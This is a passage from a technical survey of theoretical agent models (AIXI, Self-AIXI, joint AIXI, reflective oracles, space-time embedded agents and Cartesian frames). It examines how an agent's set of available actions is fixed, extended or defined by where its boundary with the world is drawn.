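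The robot's discoveries don't have this gap, because every useful action was a sequence of postures that its motors could already produce. In AIXI's terms, it found new plans made from existing symbols. The same is true of the much more recent system in *LAGO* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), where a main language-model agent creates specialised helper agents and keeps the successful ones in a library. At each step, the main agent can use a basic tool, call a helper from the library or create a new one. Its action set therefore grows as it works, but every helper still works through the basic tools that were there from the start. On 150 real software bugs, the system fixed 60.3%, compared with 57.3% and 49.3% for two systems that used the same language model without such a library. Its lead over the better of these is within the margin of error. In a smaller test, removing the library reduced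 fixes from 30 to 24 out of 50.

The agent also has to know that it may be missing an action. Halpern and colleagues point out that otherwise it carries on with the actions it has. It also has to know $D$, which they treat as the agent's own estimate of its chances. This is reasonable for random tests of a known set of combinations, but it is hard to see how a mathematician would arrive at the right function for an unknown proof technique. A wrong function can mislead the agent. If it believes that $D(1,t)$ is $1/(t+1)$ when it is really $1/(t+1)^2$, it stops after 152 tries and thinks the chance that it has missed a hidden action is below 1%, although the true chance is about 50%.

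### AIXI with an explore symbol

A designer could give AIXI's alphabet an "explore" symbol and a stock of inactive symbols. In some environments in AIXI's mixture, each "explore" sends an engineer to look for a useful device. When the engineer finds one, an inactive symbol starts to operate it, and a lamp comes on. Since these symbols are in its alphabet from the start, AIXI is only uncertain about what they do, whereas Halpern and colleagues' agent is unaware of its hidden actions.

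AIXI wouldn't need to be told the chances of success, since its mixture includes an environment for every computable $D$. But it would face the same limits. If the engineer's chance of success on try $t$ is $1/(t+1)^2$, AIXI has at most a 50% chance of ever getting the device, however good its predictions are.

AIXI might also give up a search that would eventually succeed. Suppose its best known action earns 0.5 per step, and it thinks there is a 10% chance that a device exists which would earn 1 per step. If the device exists, each try finds it with probability 0.2. A try takes one step and earns nothing. With $N$ steps left and a current probability $p$ that the device exists, another try is worthwhile if

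$$0.2\,p\times 0.5\,(N-1)>0.5$$

With 100 steps left, AIXI starts exploring. Each failure lowers $p$. After four failures, $p$ is about 4.4%, and another try would no longer raise AIXI's expected reward. If the device exists, AIXI has a 41% chance of missing it, because $0.8^4\approx 0.41$. URMAX would search for longer, because it aims to maximize average reward over an unlimited future, and no finite search can reduce that average.

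## Does predicting its own actions give an agent new ones?

AIXI assigns a probability to every possible percept but none to its own actions. It assumes that at every later step it will take whichever action looks best at the time. Some newer agents also predict their own actions, which they learn to do from their past behaviour. Such an agent can learn that it often fails to press a button when it means to, or that another machine always makes the same choices it does. This can change what the agent expects from its actions, but it is less clear that it gives the agent new actions to choose from.

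### An agent that learns its own habits

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined an agent called Self-AIXI, which keeps two separate mixtures. One is a mixture $\xi$ over environments, as in AIXI. The other is a mixture $\zeta$ over policies, each of which is a hypothesis about how the agent itself behaves. Percepts change the weights in $\xi$, and the agent's own actions change the weights in $\zeta$. At each step the agent outputs

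$$a_t=\arg\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI's formula has a "max" for every future step, but this one has a "max" only for the present step.

The two-button game from the first section shows the difference. The left button gives a coin half the time. There is a 0.4 probability that the right button always gives a coin and a 0.6 probability that it never does. The agent presses twice, and its best first press depends on what it expects to do second.

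| What the agent predicts for its second press | Value of left first | Value of right first | First press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either button, equally likely | 0.95 | 0.85 | Left |
| Always left | 1.0 | 0.9 | Left |
| Whichever button is then better | 1.0 | 1.1 | Right |

In the last row the agent behaves like AIXI. It can learn to do so by playing the game many times, with a new machine each time. At the second press it has no later presses to plan for, so it chooses the better button, and $\zeta$ can learn to predict this choice. The agent's one step of planning then uses a prediction that already includes another step. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that repeating this process extends the planning further ahead.

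But the agent can also get stuck in the second row. It first presses left, and left is then the better button again, so its record contains only left presses. This record fits both "press the better button" and the simpler habit "always press left". If $\zeta$ predicts the simpler habit, the agent expects to ignore whatever it learns from the right button. It therefore never presses right, and its prediction about itself stays correct.

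Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's under two assumptions. The first is that the agent's own policy is one of the hypotheses in $\zeta$. The second excludes traps like the one above by limiting how much larger the self-model's shortfall from the best behaviour can be after an unusual action than after the agent's usual ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shortfall must be less than about 11% larger. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the second assumption holds except in exotic cases, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that a similar condition fails for mixtures with Solomonoff's prior.

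*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) replaces the second assumption by making the agent explore at random. With probability $1-\tau$ the agent takes the action that looks best, and otherwise it picks uniformly from $\mathcal{A}$. It eventually comes within a small margin of the best possible performance if the true environment and its own policy are among its hypotheses. With two buttons and $\tau=0.1$, it presses the worse-looking one 5% of the time, which gets it out of the trap. At the terminal with the hidden arm, it would type 01101001 about once every 200,000 steps even if it always thought 0 was the better key. The agent would never press a middle button, because the random choice covers only the symbols in $\mathcal{A}$.

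Self-prediction can help an agent deal with damage. In the earlier example, a magnet turned 30% of a robot's presses into waits, and an agent that accepted the recorded actions saw no reason to move it. Self-AIXI would learn from the same record that it waits 30% of the time when the magnet is there. It would therefore expect 0.7 points per future step with the magnet and 1 without it, and would push the magnet away if at least five steps remained. It would treat the fault as part of its own behavior and remove the cause using an action it already had.

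### Hypotheses that include the agent

Catt and colleagues left open which policies $\zeta$ should contain. A mixture over all computable policies is not computable, so the policy of an agent that consults it may not be included. Adding that policy doesn't solve the problem, because it changes the mixture, which may change the policy.

Self-prediction can also lead to contradiction, because a program could obtain a prediction of its own action and then do the opposite. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this problem with what they called a reflective oracle. It answers questions of the form "does program $T$ output left with a probability greater than $p$?", even if $T$ itself consults the oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller, but it may answer at random if the two are equal.

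*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes how an oracle can answer a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The program asks the oracle whether it will press left with probability greater than 1/2, then presses right if the answer is yes and left if the answer is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program presses left with probability exactly 1/2, and the rules allow a random answer in that case.

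In reflective AIXI, environments can consult such an oracle, so the agent's hypotheses can include other agents like itself. Wyeth and colleagues proved that the oracle also solves Self-AIXI's problem, because with it there is a class of policies that includes the agent's own. Some of these oracles are limit computable, unlike AIXI.

They also proved that if several agents play an unknown computable game, and each uses Thompson sampling over environments of this kind, the probability that each agent's policy is nearly the best reply to the others tends to 1. Wyeth and colleagues describe these players as initially unaware that they have opponents. Strictly, the players are uncertain about this, because they give positive weight to environments with opponents from the start.

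The oracle keeps every policy within the given alphabet. A program on the list may print anything, but if it prints a symbol that isn't one of the agent's actions, the oracle treats the program as if it had never halted and divides that symbol's probability among the actions. For example, if an agent can only choose "left" or "right", and a program prints "left" 50% of the time, "right" 20% and "middle" 30%, the oracle might turn this into 60% left and 40% right.

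Players in the same game can have different sets of actions if the oracle tracks which symbols belong to which player. An agent with two actions can then predict how an opponent will use a third action that the agent lacks, but the agent's own policy still covers only its two.

### Pressing a button as evidence

Wyeth and Hutter studied a more direct way to put actions inside the prior. Their agent, joint AIXI, applies Solomonoff's mixture $M$ to the whole history of actions and percepts, as if the actions were just more data. Each hypothesis $\nu_i$ now predicts both what the agent does and what the world does. To find out what would follow an action, the agent conditions on it:

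$$M(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\sum_i \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h\,a_t)}{M(h\,a_t)}\;\nu_i(e_t\mid h\,a_t)$$

The fraction is the weight of hypothesis $i$ after history $h$ and action $a_t$. It is larger for hypotheses that gave $a_t$ a higher probability, so the agent's own action counts as evidence, unlike in AIXI.

Suppose joint AIXI considers two hypotheses with equal weight. In the first, the right button works and the agent presses it 90% of the time. In the second, the right button never works and the agent presses it 10% of the time. In both, the left button gives a coin 60% of the time. AIXI would give the right button a 50% chance of working and press left. Joint AIXI calculates that if it presses right, the button works with probability

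$$\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.1}=0.9$$

so it presses right. Theorists call this way of choosing evidential decision theory. It is reasonable if, for example, somebody trained the agent on this very machine, since its inclination to press right would then reflect how the machine works. If there is no such connection, the agent has talked itself into a bad bet.

Joint AIXI also has trouble predicting itself. Its policy is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of the usual guarantees apply to its actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. They tested this in a very simple environment where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward.

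Joint AIXI's mixture can fail to learn even this. For some incomputable sequence of actions, the probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct rewards tends to zero. For comparison, a predictor that gave each correct reward a probability of 0.9 would give 100 of them in a row a probability of about 0.00003. AIXI's own mixture can't fail this way because the echoing environment is one of its hypotheses. That hypothesis predicts every reward perfectly, so the probability AIXI's mixture gives to the whole sequence of correct rewards never falls below the hypothesis's initial weight.

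The outcome is better if the agent first normalises its mixture. Because some programs stop producing output, the mixture's probabilities for the next percept can sum to less than 1. For example, it might give 0.6 to the percept "coin" and 0.1 to the percept "nothing", which normalising rescales to about 0.86 and 0.14. Wyeth and Hutter proved that in every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, the probability the normalised mixture gives to the correct next percept tends to 1, whatever the actions are, as long as the percepts never stop.

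Together, the two theorems show that the original mixture fails in the echoing environment by repeatedly assigning probability to the history ending. It can't keep predicting the wrong reward, because rescaling corrects its predictions. Martin and colleagues would interpret the probability missing from those predictions as a fear of death.

Neither theorem shows how joint AIXI behaves when it picks its own actions. It may never produce the adversary's sequence, so the failure may never arise. The positive result covers only deterministic environments, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to random ones. It also covers only percepts that follow the actions the agent takes, so an agent that always pressed the left button could predict perfectly what follows a left press and still be wrong about the right button. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable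 environments.

Joint AIXI's alphabet is fixed, like AIXI's. To simplify the notation, Wyeth and Hutter enlarge the smaller of the action and percept sets until the two match. This can add symbols, but only before the first step, so they are at best inactive symbols.

Ortega's agent avoids the bad bet because it doesn't treat its own actions as evidence. It samples its next action from its own predictions instead of maximising, so it can only output actions that its hypotheses about histories already include.

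### Playing against a copy

*Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth's sequel to the work on joint AIXI, combines the use of actions as evidence with a universal predictor based on reflective oracles. An agent that uses its actions as evidence compares what it should expect after each one, so it needs a list of actions to compare.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops a similar combination in detail. Each hypothesis, which the paper calls a universe, jointly describes the agent and everything around it. The combination helps most when the agent meets others like itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

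Now suppose the agent thinks with probability $\alpha$ that the other player is an exact copy, which will make the same choice. Otherwise the other player is a stranger who cooperates with probability $c$ regardless. Assume also that the agent's choice doesn't affect how likely it thinks a copy is. It then expects more from cooperating if

$$2\alpha+2c(1-\alpha)>\alpha+(1+2c)(1-\alpha)$$

which simplifies to $\alpha>1/2$, whatever $c$ is. AIXI's ordinary reasoning about consequences would recommend defecting, on the grounds that its choice can't affect the copy.

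Solomonoff's prior encourages this kind of reasoning. If an agent's program is 1,000 bits long, the description of a universe with two copies of the agent needs to include that program only once. Such a universe therefore gets about $2^{1000}$ times as much weight as one in which the second player runs some particular unrelated program of the same length. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that, for any universal machine, the prior links some agents to their environments arbitrarily strongly.

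The agent has found a reason to cooperate, but cooperating was already one of its two actions. More generally, if an embedded agent of this kind plans fully, one can treat its predictions for each action as a single environment, and a Cartesian agent with that environment would behave the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Cartesian agent would believe that its choice causes the other player to match it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that this belief is false, since the copy is a separate agent. It also notes that the two designs can differ once they use their uncertainty to guide exploration. Even then, putting the agent's actions inside the prior can't give it an action that the Cartesian agent lacks.

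The convergence results require the mixture to give positive weight to the true universe, including the agent itself. Reflective oracles make this possible, and so does a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which answers queries about the mixture's own predictions. The inductor doesn't redistribute the probability of programs that never halt, but all agents that use it must have the same prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. With either device, the agent's predictions about what it will do and see become accurate, but its choices may still be poor. For any deterministic policies, there are beliefs, much like a dogmatic prior, that make them look optimal and that experience never contradicts.

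These agents also need a finite set of actions, each with a positive probability after every history. Otherwise the agent might have to divide zero by zero, like the agent choosing between the $5 and the $10. One universe in which the agent acts at random is enough to meet this condition. But the random agent in that universe chooses from the same list of actions, so a middle button that isn't on the list has no probability.

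In the universal version, the code for writing actions as bits has no unused codewords either. With two buttons, 0 could stand for left and 1 for right, which leaves no codeword for a third. An engineer could add a middle button by changing right to 10 and using 11 for middle. A hypothesis that printed 1 for right would then have printed only the first bit of a two-bit codeword.

Predicting its own actions may still lead an agent to seek more control. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) connects Self-AIXI with empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later perceives. An agent that values empowerment might prefer a room full of working switches to an empty one, because the same button presses can do more there. The size of the action set limits this influence to at most one bit per step with two buttons, and a working third button would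 raise the limit to about 1.58 bits.

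## Can a theory of agents do without a given set of actions?

Every agent described so far chooses from a set of actions that somebody fixed before it started. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring tried to remove that set by making the agent part of the world it acts on. They began with an agent that still has such a set and ended with one that is only a pattern in the world's memory.

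### From actions to memory contents

Orseau and Ring start with a program on a limited machine. At each step the program has a fixed amount of computing time and a fixed number of bits for its code and memory combined. In that time it outputs an ordinary action and the program that will run at the next step. If it is too slow, the machine uses default values. The program receives only the latest observation, so it can keep earlier ones only by writing them into the next program.

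Let $\pi_t$ be the program at step $t$ and $h$ the history so far. The value of running $\pi_t$ is

$$V(\pi_t,h)=\sum_{a_t,\,\pi_{t+1}}\pi_t(a_t,\pi_{t+1}\mid o_{t-1})\sum_{o_t}\rho(o_t\mid h\,a_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(h')+V(\pi_{t+1},h')\big],\qquad h'=h\,a_t\,o_t$$

The first factor is the probability that the program outputs this action and this next program. The prior $\rho$ then gives the probability of each observation, $u$ scores the resulting history, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. Unlike AIXI's formula, this one contains no "max". The only maximisation is over the first program:

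$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1}V(\pi_1)$$

This agent has an action alphabet like AIXI's, and the environment can neither see nor change its program. In the next version, which Orseau and Ring call space-embedded, the agent's code and memory are stored in the environment. The program proposes an action $a'_t$ and a next program $\pi'_{t+1}$. The environment returns an observation $o'_t$ and the program that will really run, $\pi_{t+1}$. This may be the program that the agent proposed, but a virus may have changed a few bytes, or a technician may have installed an update. The formula keeps its shape:

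$$V(\pi_t,h)=\sum_{a_t=\langle a'_t,\pi'_{t+1}\rangle}\pi_t(a_t\mid o'_{t-1})\sum_{o_t=\langle o'_t,\pi_{t+1}\rangle}\rho(o_t\mid h\,a_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(h')+V(\pi_{t+1},h')\big]$$

At this point the separate action alphabet becomes unnecessary. Nothing in the formula uses $a'_t$ or $\pi'_{t+1}$ on its own, and the environment can write any observation directly into $\pi_{t+1}$. Actions, observations and programs can therefore all be strings of the same kind, namely possible contents of the agent's memory. The program writes a string $\pi'_t$, and the environment turns it into $\pi_{t+1}$. If $h$ now records the earlier memory contents, the value is

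$$V(\pi_t,h)=\sum_{\pi'_t}\pi_t(\pi'_t)\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid h')\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(h'\pi_{t+1})+V(\pi_{t+1},h')\big],\qquad h'=h\,\pi_t\,\pi'_t$$

A motor command is now a pattern of bits in a part of memory wired to a motor. If an engineer wires the middle button to another memory cell, nobody has to add a symbol to an alphabet, because the program could already write to that cell. Only the environment's response has changed. Each unused cell therefore works like an inactive symbol. Orseau and Ring point out that this agent can also predict that people will give it new sensors or better code, whereas AIXI could at most learn how such changes affect its percepts.

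A separate device still runs the space-embedded agent's program, instantly and without limits. Orseau and Ring remove this device by letting the environment compute the agent as well. They replace the factor $\pi_t(\pi'_t)$ with a probability that comes from the environment. The program's change to its memory and the world's change to that memory are then two steps of one process, and merging them gives

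$$V(\pi_{1:t-1})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{1:t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

This is the value of a space-time-embedded agent. $\pi_t$ is just the contents of some part of the world at step $t$, and the formula has no term for the agent's output. It also needs no limit on computing time, since the world's laws determine how much computing happens between steps. $\rho$ also covers the heat that a calculation produces. In the HeatingUp game, the value of Rob's first program would depend on how Omega responds when Rob's machine warms up.

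### Why the first program needs a maximum length

The designer still has to fix one number in advance, the maximum length of the first program. Orseau and Ring note that without this limit, the best first program might be infinitely long. For example, suppose the agent receives a new question at every step, is rewarded for correct answers, and can answer only by looking the answer up in memory. A program that stores more answers always does better, so no finite program is the best.

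With a limit of $l$ bits, there are at most $2^{l+1}-1$ first programs (2,047 for ten bits), so one of them must have the highest value. Hutter made AIXI's action alphabet finite for a similar reason. The theory therefore still involves choosing the best member of a finite set that somebody fixed in advance, but the set consists of programs, and the choice happens only once.

The limit applies only to the first step. After that, the agent can grow as far as the world allows, for example by taking over more memory or building an arm.

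### Keeping a heart alive

Orseau and Ring illustrate the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each either alive or dead. Simple rules determine a cell's next state from its own state and those of its eight neighbours. The designer chooses the starting state of a square of cells, and this starting state is the agent's first program. The cells around the square may be in any state.

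Part of the square contains a pattern called the agent's "heart". The agent scores 1 at every step while this pattern survives and 0 otherwise. Gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside and destroy it. The best first program is the one whose heart survives for the greatest expected number of steps. If the square is large enough, such a program may have to learn about its surroundings and respond to them intelligently. It need not contain a description of its goal, because the score is defined in the designer's formula.

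In a small example with invented numbers, a world lasts ten steps, and each step counts for one tenth of the score. The designer doesn't know what surrounds the square, but thinks there is a 30% chance that a glider will hit it at step 3. One candidate program, the sleeper, never changes. Another, the sentinel, scans for gliders and moves its heart out of their way. But scanning scatters debris, and after eight steps of scanning the debris destroys the heart.

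| First program | Steps survived without a glider (70%) | Steps survived with a glider (30%) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper | 10 | 2 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 |
| Sentinel | 8 | 8 | 0.80 |

The sentinel is better, but it would be worse if the chance of a glider were below 25%. A program that scanned for three steps and then stopped would be better than both, because its heart would survive all ten steps. If the designer had listed the agent's actions as "move" and "stay", the list would have left out scanning less, just as AIXItl's actions in the HeatingUp game left out computing less. Here the designer doesn't have to list it, because every pattern that fits into the square is a candidate.

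But no first program is best in every world. Orseau and Ring remark that for each agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. The environment only has to compare the agent's code with a stored copy, so if the designer added one useless cell to the punished program, it would get the full reward. AIXI's mixture contains no such environment, because its environments respond only to an agent's outputs.

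This rules out an agent that eventually does as well as every other agent in all environments, but it doesn't prevent one program from having the highest average performance. An environment that punishes a single program has to contain a description of that program. If the description takes at least 1,000 bits, a simplicity prior gives the environment a weight of about $2^{-1000}$. Environments that check for a short pattern, as Omega does in the Precommitment game, get far more weight, and a good first program would have to allow for them.

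### Who chooses the first program?

The sentinel's cells change according to the rules of the grid, and it doesn't compare moving with staying. That comparison took place before the world started. Orseau and Ring accept this. In their model, only the process that defines the first program (programmers, for example) exercises "genuine choice". They add that the programmers are part of the environment too. But if $\rho$ describes the programmers, it already determines which program they write, and no choice remains for the maximisation.

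*Embedded Agency* objects that this approach defines intelligence through a kind of super-intelligent designer, who considers reality from outside and picks an agent to put into it. An agent inside the world can't take that position. In the choice between the $5 and the $10, the designer can simply try a program that takes the $5, try one that takes the $10, and compare the results. An agent that knows its own program has trouble even making sense of the comparison. Swapping one agent for another also requires that somebody has already divided the universe into an agent and a world with a hole for it, and according to *Embedded Agency*, most of the difficulty lies in making that division.

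One defence of the model is that people who build AI systems do have to choose a first program and leave the rest to the world. Orseau and Ring say that their equation describes exactly this task. It also avoids the puzzles of self-reference, because it scores each program by what happens when the world runs it. The best program will reason about itself as much as is useful, and the theory doesn't have to specify how. The equation is a reasonable account of what makes one agent better than another, but it doesn't explain how an agent should think, which is what *Embedded Agency* asks for.

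Fallenstein and Soares observed that an agent deciding what its next version should be has much the same task as its programmers had. Unlike AIXI, the kind of agent they describe would see its future versions as an ordinary part of the world, and would have to convince itself that they will behave well. It could then use the same reasoning to assess a small change, a complete redesign or no change at all.

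To study this choice, they simplified the model to a single observation $o$ and a single action $a$, both from finite sets. This brings back the fixed action alphabet, though each action now specifies both a physical command and the agent's internal state afterwards. Suppose action $a$ leaves the agent with a policy $\pi'$ for its next observation $o'$. The expected utility of the action is

$$EU(o,a)=P'(*)\,EU'_*+\sum_{o'}P'(o')\,EU'(o',\pi'(o'))$$

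The term $P'(*)$ is the probability that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, so that receiving an observation and carrying out an action no longer describes what the agent does. For example, the machine may catch fire, or someone may rewrite its program. $EU'_*$ is the expected utility if the boundary breaks down.

Suppose a breakdown is worth 0.2. With its present processor, the agent has a 1% chance of a breakdown and otherwise expects 0.7, for an expected value of 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.695. With a faster but less reliable processor, it has a 20% chance of a breakdown and otherwise expects 0.8, for an expected value of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so it should keep its present processor. AIXI's formula has no term for breakdowns. But the term used here combines everything that could happen outside the interface into one probability and one value, and gives the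 agent no way to act once the interface has failed.

Moving the choice inside also creates a problem of trust. An agent that approves changes only on the basis of a proof has to trust the proofs of a successor that follows the same rule. Suppose the agent wants somebody to press a button at any time. It reasons that if it does nothing now, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later, so it is fine to wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

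An agent that uses only standard mathematics avoids the paradox because it can't prove that its successor's proofs are reliable. It therefore presses the button at once, but for the same reason it can't approve rewrites that are obviously safe. One partial remedy gives each version a slightly weaker proof system than the one before, so an agent starting at level seven can justify only seven rewrites. Another allows unlimited rewrites, but only for claims that something holds at every time, such as "the AI has not destroyed the world by time $t$", and only if one can check the claim for each $t$. The outside designer avoids these difficulties because the designer's task doesn't require trusting a later version of the designer.

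### Getting inputs and outputs back from a boundary

Wyeth and Hutter object instead that the space-time-embedded model assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence, though they agree that it seems to cover every problem of embeddedness. The value formula applies to anything that occupies part of the world, including a stone. It gives the sleeper a higher value than the sentinel when gliders are rare. Without further assumptions about $\rho$, we can't infer whether a good program learns, explores or plans.

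Orseau and Ring concede that their model may be a step backward for AI with a narrow task, because it hides the loop of actions and observations and makes it harder to reason about what the agent does. They also say that people know far too little about $\rho$, which would have to describe the universe. They reply that general AI systems will be mortal and will depend on their surroundings for computing power, and that simpler models leave out both facts.

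Another approach is to add assumptions about the world. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) consider worlds, such as the Game of Life, that can run any program and where every cell follows the same local rule, so that its next state depends on only a few cells. They represent an agent as a finite set of cells with an internal state, inputs and outputs. If the outside cells that can affect the internal state are exactly the agent's inputs, then the agent is equivalent to a policy acting in an ordinary environment with a partly hidden state. The location of the agent's boundary thus determines the actions and observations that Orseau and Ring removed.

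In the Game of Life, one can count the possible inputs and outputs of a block of cells. A three by three block has 16 cells around it, so the outside world can affect its next state in at most $2^{16}$ = 65,536 ways. Only its 8 outer cells touch the outside, so it has at most $2^8$ = 256 possible outputs. A four by four block has 12 outer cells and up to $2^{12}$ = 4,096 outputs. A pattern that grows from the smaller block to the larger one can therefore gain outputs, so its action alphabet is finite at every moment but not fixed for all time.

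The extra assumptions also lead to theorems about learning, which partly answers Wyeth and Hutter. Lewandowski and colleagues define "interactivity" as the amount by which an agent's past behaviour shortens the description of its future behaviour. It is high when the agent's behaviour is complicated but predictable from its experience. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity. Using a version based on the agent's own prediction errors, they also show that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

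Somebody still has to decide which cells make up the agent. Orseau and Ring note that the heart may drift away from the original square, and that the boundary may blur or disappear soon after the start. The score could even depend on the entire grid. They say their framework lets people discuss where an agent ends, but they don't answer the question.

### One world, many sets of options

A mathematical theory of such divisions already exists. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, start with a set $W$ of possible worlds and define a Cartesian frame as three things:

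$$C=(A,E,\cdot),\qquad \cdot:A\times E\to W$$

Here $A$ is the set of options the agent can choose from, $E$ is the set of states the environment can be in, and $a\cdot e$ is the world that results from option $a$ and state $e$. One can write a frame as a table with a row for each option and a column for each state. The theory assumes the agent can choose freely among the rows, so it still needs a set of actions. But that set belongs to the frame, and the same worlds can have many frames.

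Suppose a machine presses either the left or the right button, while an engineer beside it either presses the middle button or waits. If the boundary runs around the machine, the frame is

| | Engineer waits | Engineer presses middle |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine presses left** | Left only | Left and middle |
| **Machine presses right** | Right only | Right and middle |

The machine has two options, and neither guarantees that the middle button goes down. Now draw the boundary around the machine and the engineer together. This agent has four options, one for each of the four worlds, and its environment has only one state:

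| | The only state |
|---|---|
| **Left, wait** | Left only |
| **Left, press middle** | Left and middle |
| **Right, wait** | Right only |
| **Right, press middle** | Right and middle |

Pressing the middle button is now one of the agent's options, although nothing in the room has changed. Garrabrant and colleagues call this step internalising, because it moves part of the environment into the agent, and they call the reverse externalising. In general, if a world depends on three choices $x$, $y$ and $z$, one frame may have rows $x$ and columns $(y,z)$, while another has rows $(x,y)$ and columns $z$.

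Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) defines an agent's abilities without referring to outputs. An agent can ensure a fact if some row contains only worlds in which the fact is true. It controls the fact if it can ensure that the fact is true and can also ensure that it is false. The machine controls whether the left button goes down, and the machine and engineer together also control whether the middle one does. This definition doesn't require deciding whether a person's output is the movement of a mouse or the words on the screen.

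Internalising limits what an agent can observe, because an agent can't observe anything it controls. In this theory, observing a fact means being able to make one's choice depend on it. Suppose an agent can make a fact true with one option and false with another. To observe the fact, it would need an option that has the same effect as the second option if the fact is true and the first if it is false. That option would make the fact false whenever it was true and true whenever it was false, which is impossible. So once the engineer is part of the agent, the agent can't observe the engineer's press and respond to it.

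The theory also has no privileged set of basic actions. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives the example of someone who sees the weather before deciding whether to take an umbrella. This person has four options: always take it, never take it, take it only in rain, or take it only in sunshine. Each option is a row in the frame. Although it seems natural to call the first two actions and the last two policies, one could equally treat the last two, "match the weather" and "do the opposite", as the basic actions and build the first two from them.

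### Finding a new road

Garrabrant and colleagues use the theory to describe an agent that gains an option. In their example, a driver who can take a seaside road or a highway discovers a country road. The numbers represent how much she likes the result.

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seaside road** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **Highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Country road (new)** | 6 | 6 | 6 |

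A morphism links the frame with two rows to the frame with three. It consists of a function $g$ from the old options to the new ones and a function $h$ from the new environment's states back to the old ones. They have to fit together so that, for every old option $a$ and new state $f$,

$$a\cdot h(f)=g(a)\star f$$

where $\star$ gives the results in the new frame. In this example, $g$ sends each old road to itself, $h$ does the same for the weather, and the equation holds because the numbers for the old roads haven't changed. Garrabrant and colleagues also read the relation in the other direction: the driver with two roads is like a driver with three who has committed herself not to use the country road.

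The morphism places no condition on the new row, so it would exist even if the country road were worth 0 in all weathers. The theory therefore describes how the old and new options fit together, but does not help the driver predict what the new road will be like. Extending a prior to the middle button raised the same difficulty. The theory also does not describe the discovery itself, since the mathematician writes down both tables.

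### Which boundary should an agent use?

The choice of frame can reverse a decision. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better if one treats a single player as the agent. If the players are exact copies that always do the same thing, one can treat both together as the agent. Its only options are then "both cooperate", which earns each player 2, and "both defect", which earns each player 1, so cooperating is better. *Embedded Agency* left open where an agent should draw the boundary around itself. Cartesian frames describe both boundaries precisely but don't determine which one to use.

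A wide boundary can be a disadvantage. Suppose the machine earns 1 if the middle button goes down, and the engineer presses it 30% of the time whatever the machine does. The best option earns 1 in the frame that includes the engineer, while both options in the machine's own frame earn 0.3 on average. Both tables are correct, but if the machine plans with the wide one, it will count on a press that the engineer may not make.

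The theory has no rule for this choice. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* aims only to find out what an agent's options are, not what the agent does or should do. The version by Garrabrant and colleagues has no probabilities yet, so it can't express the 30% chance in the example or the claim that an agent maximises expected utility. Garrabrant's *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022) argues that dividing the world into agent and environment settles every question about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. This makes the division central to any decision. Garrabrant had earlier hoped to find one true way of dividing the world into its basic parts, but by then no longer expected it to be so simple.

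The same problem arises for ordinary learning systems. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries. A person's stick could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. If a program learns with a neural network, the agent could include the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. The choice of boundary can change important properties, including which policy is optimal.

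Abel and colleagues suggest that one might choose the frame that best predicts or explains a system's behaviour, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is useful to treat some systems as agents. An observer who applied this test to the machine and the engineer for long enough would find that the engineer's presses don't depend on what the machine does, which is a reason to leave the engineer outside the boundary. But Abel and colleagues leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. An agent that applied the test to itself would also need to try things and see what follows, so it would already have to be using one division of the world while it looked for a better one.
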